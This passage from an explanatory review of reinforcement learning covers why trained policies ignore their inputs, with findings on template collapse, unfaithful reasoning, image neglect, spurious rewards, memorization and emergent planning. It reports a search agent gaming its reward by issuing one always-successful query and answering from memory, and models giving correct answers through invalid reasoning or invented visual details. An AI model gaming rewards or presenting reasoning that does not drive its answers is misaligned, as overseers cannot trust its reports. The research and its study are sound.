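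Using more prompts per training step can provide some of the filter's benefit. Each step used 128 attempts, normally 16 at each of 8 prompts. With that layout, the filter raised Sokoban success from 15.6 to 23.6 per cent in one experiment. Making one attempt at each of 128 prompts, without the filter, also gave 23.6 per cent.

Reward variance is useful only when it reflects the quality of the attempts. In FrozenLake, the researchers varied how often the agent's moves went astray at random. The filter clearly helped up to a rate of 50 per cent, but its advantage disappeared at 80 to 100 per cent because the variance came mostly from luck. The filter also can't distinguish well between prompts if they all have similar variance. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. The ratio was 1.29 and 1.16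 in two Sokoban settings where the filter helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where success fell by 5 points, but three settings are too few to establish a threshold.

In the filtering experiments, the detector's score was also only loosely related to success. An unfiltered Sokoban agent peaked at 17 per cent success, when 54 per cent of its texts matched their prompts. With one alternative filter, success reached 45 per cent although only 36 per cent of the texts matched. Another filter, which selected by text length, produced 91 per cent matches and 16 per cent success. Developers could therefore treat a fall in the detector's score as a reason to look more closely, but they would choose badly if they just picked the run with the highest score.

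No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments so far. The related findings come from other agents and other tests.

### Does shorter reasoning mean collapse?

The agents' output grew shorter in all eight training runs for which Wang and colleagues plotted its length. The researchers treat this as a visible sign of template collapse, but one of the eight was the filtered Sokoban run, where the filtering should have protected the reasoning. Output can also shorten because an agent has learned what matters and needs fewer words. For example, "The box is left of the target, so push right" is short but depends entirely on the board.

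Length is a poor measure of effort. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small language models from scratch to find routes through mazes. Before giving the route, each model wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. The length of the model's text had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the number of steps A* would need in mazes like those in training, but only 0.02 in mazes of another kind. The model had apparently learned how long such texts usually were, rather than working harder on harder problems. Running the prompt-matching test on early and late texts would better distinguish efficiency from collapse, since efficient reasoning should still match its prompt.

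### Reasoning that ignores the task, and actions that do not

An agent reads both the prompt and its own reasoning before it acts, so it can take what it needs straight from the prompt. Its actions can therefore depend on the prompt X even when its reasoning Z does not (I(X;Z) = 0). In some tasks, a high success rate shows that the actions depend on the prompt. Every Countdown problem has its own numbers, so no fixed action could solve 98 per cent of them.

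A model can learn to solve mazes without producing valid reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on correct search texts and another on texts shuffled between mazes, so that each text described the wrong maze. The second model never produced a valid search text for its maze, but it found a correct route in 83.3 per cent of cases, against 79.9 per cent for the first. A model trained on routes alone managed 10 per cent, so writing the irrelevant text somehow helped. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 99.5 per cent with shuffled texts and 89.6 per cent with correct ones. Models can also give correct answers with invalid reasoning when they haven't been deliberately trained on mismatched texts. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that, in school-level maths problems, invalid reasoning accompanied 0.5 per cent of correct answers at a reasoning depth of 15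 and 31.6 per cent at a depth of 23.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, found the opposite in agents that manage files. The agent has to archive only unlocked files, and must work out which are locked from a history of events. Reasoning before each step cut the share of attempts on locked files from 22.8 per cent to about 2 per cent for the model Qwen3-8B. The researchers then made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. The agent never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 pairs when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, almost as often as it moved the file when it really was unlocked (45). If this agent's reasoning stopped depending on the history, its actions would largely stop depending on it too. But swapping the reasoning made little difference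 to a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, when the file's lock had changed since the start.

Sometimes the actions collapse along with the reasoning. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to read playing cards from an image and combine them to make 24. In different situations, the agent came to write the same thought, that it should add a 10 to the formula, and to play "10". This is closer to low-entropy collapse than to template collapse. A larger model and longer training did not prevent it. Having another model score each thought did not raise the success rate, but training the agent to imitate that model's corrected versions of the thoughts did.

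In one agent trained to look up facts, the choice of search command stopped depending on the question, although the answer still did. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, gave a model four commands for searching a database and rewarded it for well-formed and relevant queries as well as correct answers. It learned to issue one query per question, always with the only command that never returns an empty result. It still answered 32.5 per cent of questions correctly, but almost entirely from memory. In a test that allowed 16 attempts per question, access to the database lowered the success rate by 0.4 points. The reward was partly responsible, because it gave credit for queries whether or not the agent used the results.

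### Image models that learn without images

Models that answer questions about pictures can similarly neglect the picture. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) replaced the images given to two reinforcement-trained models with plain black or white ones, and the models' average scores over six tests fell by only 2.2 and 0.4 points. The models often reached the right answer by inventing visual details or exploiting hints in the wording. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows one case in which a model answered correctly without the image and wrongly with it.

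Scores with blank images need a correction for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on BLINK, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The model scored 49.3 per cent with the images and 40.9 per cent with blank ones, while guessing would score 37.7 per cent. It therefore kept 83 per cent of its accuracy but only 27 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

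They also asked whether such a model learns from images during training, not just whether it uses them afterwards. They trained copies of the model on geometry problems with the real diagram, a text description of the diagram, no image, or a plain grey canvas. Before training, the model solved 17.5 per cent of new problems with the diagram and 9.0 per cent with a grey canvas. The table shows the gains from training in percentage points.

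| Shown during training | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested with grey canvases |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Text description | 17.1 | 2.4 |
| No image | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| Grey canvas | 12.5 | 1.4 |

A model trained with grey canvases in place of diagrams made about half the gain of one trained with the diagrams, and in a 7-billion-parameter model the share was nearly four fifths. The improvement still depended on having the diagrams at test time, so training on grey canvases must have made the model's existing vision more useful. The share was about the same on problems where the model had already given a readable answer before training, so learning to present answers properly doesn't explain the gain.

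A model's geometry score can also rise while its visual skill declines. Ye and colleagues made pairs of plots in which one labelled point had moved, so that the same question had a different answer for each plot. The model had to get both right. During long training on real diagrams, the 3-billion-parameter model's geometry score rose from 17.5 to about 44 per cent, while its score on these pairs fell from 45.5 to about 41 per cent. The larger model, trained for a shorter time, improved slightly on the pairs.

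The researchers then changed the problems but kept the scoring rule. The new problems showed scattered points and asked questions whose answers could not be guessed from the text, such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. On crowded plots, the larger model's accuracy rose from 42.5 to 87.5 per cent. After the first 30 training steps, it had gained about 32 percentage points with real images and essentially nothing with grey canvases. When the prompt also included a description from which the model could read the answer, it gained only 12 percentage points, although it earned nearly full reward in training. The same scoring rule therefore created a strong or weak incentive to look at the image, depending on what else was in the prompt.

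Training only on such plots reduced accuracy on ordinary image questions from 50.9 to 41.9 per cent. A mixture of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions avoided that loss and still produced more than 80 per cent of the gain in finding points.

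## When a simple policy shows that the incentives are wrong

The value of information measures how much training pays for using an input. If J(π) is a policy's average training score and X is the input, then

VoI(X) = max J(π) over all policies − max J(π) over policies that ignore X

A single simple policy can limit this number. If π₀ ignores X, the best policy without X scores at least as well as π₀, so

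VoI(X) ≤ best achievable score − J(π₀)

If π₀ comes within ε of the best achievable score, using X can add at most ε to the training score. This is the main argument for treating a simple policy as evidence about incentives. It requires knowing the best achievable score, which is 21 points in Pong but unknown in most tasks. Comparing π₀ with the best policy found so far gives only an estimate of ε.

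### An input that matters in 5 per cent of episodes

Suppose a robot carries samples to a laboratory. It earns 1 point if it arrives by a short corridor and 0.9 if it takes a longer route. In 5 per cent of episodes a closed door blocks the corridor, and a robot that drives up to it earns nothing. A robot with a camera can check the door first and earn 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995 on average. Without the camera, it earns an average of 0.95 if it always takes the corridor and 0.9 if it always takes the longer route. The camera's value of information is 0.995 − 0.95 = 0.045.

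Each term has to be the average score of the best possible policy. If the designers subtract 10 points for hitting the closed door, a blind robot that always takes the corridor averages only 0.45. But it could earn 0.9 by always taking the longer route, so the camera's value rises to 0.095, not 0.545.

A small value is easy to miss in testing and hard to learn from. In 20 test episodes, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that the door never closes. A robot that recognizes every closed door but also takes the longer route at half of the open ones averages 0.9475, slightly less than a robot that never looks. Training may therefore discourage the robot from using its camera until it can tell fairly reliably whether the door is open.

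### Response incentives

Designers can sometimes rule out an incentive before training. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. One node is the decision, others are rewards, and an arrow into the decision means that the policy observes that variable. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the decision in some circumstances.

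Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The test has two steps:

1. Delete the arrow from any observation that cannot help. An observation cannot help if, given the decision and the other observations, the diagram makes it independent of the rewards that the decision affects. This removes gender.
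2. Look for a path of arrows from the variable to the decision. Race still has one, through the school.

Race has no value of information here because it adds nothing once the predictor knows the school, but an optimal predictor can still respond to race through the school. If the university hides the school from the predictor, race can no longer influence the prediction this way. Knowing race would then be useful, but the predictor doesn't have access to it.

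If the test leaves no path, some optimal policy does not respond to the variable, whatever the probabilities and rewards. If a path remains, some probabilities and rewards consistent with the diagram would create a response incentive, but the actual ones may not. For example, a diagram of CoinRun has a path from the coin through the image to the action, and the coin determines the reward, so the test would not rule out a response incentive on the coin. Yet looking for the coin is almost worthless in the training levels, because its position is fixed.

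Everitt and colleagues note that the method cannot compare the strength of incentives, requires the causal relationships to be known, and covers only a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. The definition also applies only to optimal policies. A trained network may be suboptimal, or may respond to a variable that an equally good policy would ignore.

### Scoring three policies twice

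A designer who suspects a simple policy can look for the cause by comparing three policies:

- the trained policy;
- the best simple policy that does without the input, such as a fixed sequence, a single repeated action or a network retrained with that input blanked;
- the best known policy that uses the input, which may be a person, a hand-written controller or a network trained on more varied data.

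Each policy needs a score on the training objective and a score on the intended one. The second score should include new situations in which the input and its possible substitutes disagree. Computing the original reward in those situations also helps, because it distinguishes a bad reward from narrow training data.

| Training objective | Intended objective | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The policy that uses the input clearly beats the trained one | Any result | Failed learning |
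| The simple policy matches it | The simple policy falls behind, and so does its original reward in new situations | Training data or environment too narrow |
| The simple policy matches or beats it | The simple policy falls behind, but its original reward stays high | Wrong reward |
| The simple policy matches it | The simple policy matches it here too | Task easier than assumed |

Whether the simple policy matches the trained one depends on how much results vary between training runs and on the stakes. A gap of 0.045 could be smaller than that variation, yet the designers of the laboratory robot might care a great deal about closed doors. The comparison also doesn't show what the trained network responds to.

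Applied to the earlier cases, the comparison gives these results:

| Simple policy | Evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Always pressing Up in Freeway | 21 points, against about 32 for a better network | Failed learning |
| Fixed sequences in other deterministic Atari games | No loss of score without screen-dependent branches | Environment too narrow |
| Following the opponent's paddle in Pong | 17.2 points, against 17.5 for agents denied its position | Environment too narrow |
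| Punching monkeys in Kangaroo | 13,525 points after long training, against 4,050 for agents that climbed | Wrong reward |
| Running right in CoinRun | Near-perfect in training levels, but misses many moved coins | Environment too narrow |
| Two-valued motor commands | As good as the full range on most simulated tasks | Task easier than assumed; wrong reward if the policy is for real motors |
| Walking or swimming to a preset rhythm | Swimmer: 356, against 334 with sensors; HalfCheetah: 2,400, against 11,267 | Swimmer easier than assumed; HalfCheetah probably rewards feedback |
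| Extending the car's recent motion | 0.35 metres of error with or without cameras | Data too narrow |
| Ignoring a robot arm's instruction | 44.6% success in kitchen tasks, against 47.8% | Data too narrow |
| Writing longer answers | 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT within length bands | Wrong reward |
| Grading an answer without its question | Score gaps survive a change of question | Comparisons too narrow |
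| Giving one answer per request | One US state earns as much as an even mixture | Wrong reward for random choices; no fault in arithmetic |
| Reasoning from a template | Sokoban: 12.9% success, against 28.9% with filtered prompts | Failed learning |

Some cases have two possible causes, depending on what the designers want. The cause can also lie in the system that produces the reward. When a chat model pads its answers, for example, the reward is wrong, but that reward comes from another trained network, whose data or learning may be at fault.

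### When a network stops telling situations apart

A policy can become simple during training even though the reward favours a more complex one. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five runs per setting. They monitored the network's features, which are the activity of its last hidden layer. They measured how varied the features were by their feature rank, which is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99 per cent of the variation across a batch of situations.

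The rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot set-ups (four robots, each with two types of network unit). Performance collapsed in three games and on three robots. In the collapsed networks that were examined, the units in the last hidden layer had stopped responding, so the output depended only on a constant term. The policy chose almost evenly among the actions, with the same probabilities in every state. In the entropy identity, this means the actions stayed varied while their mutual information with the state fell to zero.

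PPO's clipping is meant to limit sudden policy changes. For each action in a batch, PPO compares the new probability with the old one and stops encouraging further change once their ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. But this limit applies only to each state's own update. If the features of two states, x and y, have shrunk to single numbers with φ(y) = αφ(x), an update for x also changes the policy in y. Encouraging an action in x makes it more likely in y if α is positive, even past y's limit, and less likely if α is negative. Clipping therefore becomes less effective as the features collapse, which can speed up the collapse. The networks also lose their ability to fit new targets, so they do not recover.

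An earlier version of the agent scored higher in the same game under the same reward. Using that version as the best known policy leads to the correct diagnosis, that learning failed. Someone who saw only the final agent might instead conclude that the game does not reward looking at the screen.

The repair supports this. Moalla and colleagues left the game and its reward alone and added a training penalty for changing the features too fast:

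penalty = average of ‖φ_new(s) − φ_old(s)‖²

where φ is the input to the units in the last hidden layer. This prevented the performance collapse in two games, Phoenix and NameThisGame. Rewards can still contribute to a collapse without being wrong. When the policy shared its features with the network that estimates future reward, the agents did better in Phoenix. After the researchers randomly hid 90 per cent of the rewards in the same game, sharing did harm. The experiments used fairly small networks without normalization layers, so collapse may be less common in other designs.

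### Better answers from random rewards

Random rewards are a harder case for the argument because they don't favour any policy. If every answer earns 1 point with probability ½, all policies average 0.5 and every input's value of information is zero. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training with such a reward made some models much better at mathematics.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. It was then trained with GRPO in runs that differed only in the reward.

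| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The spurious rewards seldom helped models from the Llama and OLMo families, so Shao and colleagues looked for a behaviour that distinguished the Qwen model. It often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and it got 60.9 per cent of those right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6 per cent.

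If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the overall score to

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5 per cent

or about 10 of the 21.4 points. This is only a rough guide, since the questions that the model first answered in words may differ from the rest. Averaged over the rewards they studied, the researchers attributed 58.3 per cent of the gain to questions on which the model switched from words to code.

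They also changed the habit directly. Making the Qwen model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When the reward for boxed answers excluded answers with Python, it no longer improved the Qwen model. With the same exclusion, the reward for wrong answers still improved its MATH-500 score, so code cannot explain all the gains. Less repetition may also explain part of them.

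Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, even though GRPO subtracts the average reward within each group of answers, so they should push up and down equally. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the limits on probability changes that GRPO takes from PPO. On average, these limits push a token's probability back up when it falls too low and back down when it rises too high. If ε is 0.2, a token with probability 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this token can never reach the upper limit, and only the upward push can occur. A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can reach both. The method therefore favours what the model was already likely to write.

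Without the limits, training did not reproduce the steady rise in code and accuracy over 650 steps. Repeated runs improved or got worse by chance. In their revised 2026 abstract, Shao and colleagues say that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

### Memorized problems and dormant skills

The model's training data may also have included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, the Qwen model completed none of the problems.

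They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards to unstable training with little or no gain, and rewards for wrong answers to a rapid collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorization explains the gains on MATH-500. The evidence of memorization is strong, but the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being unfamiliar. Their answers are long decimals, and the reward gives partial credit. The model is also less sure of its tokens, which weakens the effect of the limits according to the researchers' own analysis. They also found that part of the apparent gain came from learning to handle the chat format, since the untrained model scored higher without it.

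*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that the DeepScaleR problems it used for training are not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's training sources. The concern about MATH-500 remains, because the test problems could still be familiar to the model.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside the network. During training with wrong rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the Qwen model while the full text became less so. For Llama, both became less predictable. They also copied activity from the trained network into the original, one layer at a time. Copying it at layers 18 to 20 recovered much of the improved accuracy, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to it. But copying activity at earlier layers worked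 well too, so the experiment is better evidence of a change at layer 21 than of where retrieval begins. They also report that scaling particular units could strengthen or suppress the effect.

Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs per set of answers.

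| Source of the stored answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version | Best final score, earlier version | Best final score, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 | 9.5% | 80.0% |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 | 14.0% | 57.0% |

The earlier version started at 2.5 per cent and the later one at 13.5. Because the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version had skills it seldom used, and that random training can bring these out. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23 per cent.

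The best runs make the effect look larger than it typically is. With the earlier version's answers, the later version gained 66.5 points in its best run and 4.5 on average. Identifying that run also requires a test with correct answers, which supplies the information that the random reward left out.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) still treats the cause as an open question, with the limits, memorization and the model's initial strength as competing explanations. All three imply that a trained policy reflects its starting point as well as its incentive, so a change in behaviour during training is weak evidence that the reward favoured it. If the same habit also grows in a control run with random rewards, the intended reward may not be responsible. Repeating the experiment with another family of models can show whether the habit was present before training.

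### Game players that turned out to plan

The same kinds of test can show that a policy is more sophisticated than its design suggests. In Sokoban, a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable, so a good player has to think ahead. A type of network called DRC plays it well, although its designers gave it no planning procedure and no model of the game. Its memory has one cell for each square of the board, and it updates these cells several times before each move. Its success could come from planning or from a large collection of rules of thumb.

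Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the player's later actions from the network's memory. For each square, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the player would next enter it. Another predicted in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the player wait for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate with each update, as one would expect if the network were improving a plan.

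To check that the plan guided the player's moves, they edited the memory. They built puzzles with a short and a long route and used the probes to mark the long one as the plan. Edits in the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and push a box along it in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively. During training, the readable plans emerged at about the same time as the player became able to benefit from extra thinking time.

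Those puzzles were simple and made by hand. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Editing a box's planned direction changed the player's action to match in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked, since the player often refused moves that would trap a box. Editing the player's planned direction worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases, so the plan seems to consist mainly of box movements.

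The player sometimes walked in circles before pushing a box, which gave it more time to compute. Its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. The circling looks like a fault because the player loses 0.1 points with every step, but it earns 10 points for finishing a level.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how such a network builds its plan. Parts of its memory, called path channels, each represent movement in one direction. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference is only partly due to the number of channels erased. The network's weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and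 backwards from the targets. Obstacles send a negative signal back along a path, which removes its last few steps and lets another route develop. Four other training runs produced similar channels and weights. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 helped the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

The training levels help explain why planning was worth learning. The network studied in 2024 trained on 900,000 different levels, so no fixed sequence of moves could do well, and the layout of each board was valuable information. The edits to the network's memory don't settle whether it compares complete plans. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the player seems to evaluate a poor plan and replace it, but the 2024 study found no sign that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best. The study reports that conclusion with low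 confidence, since the network may compare plans in a way the probes could not detect.
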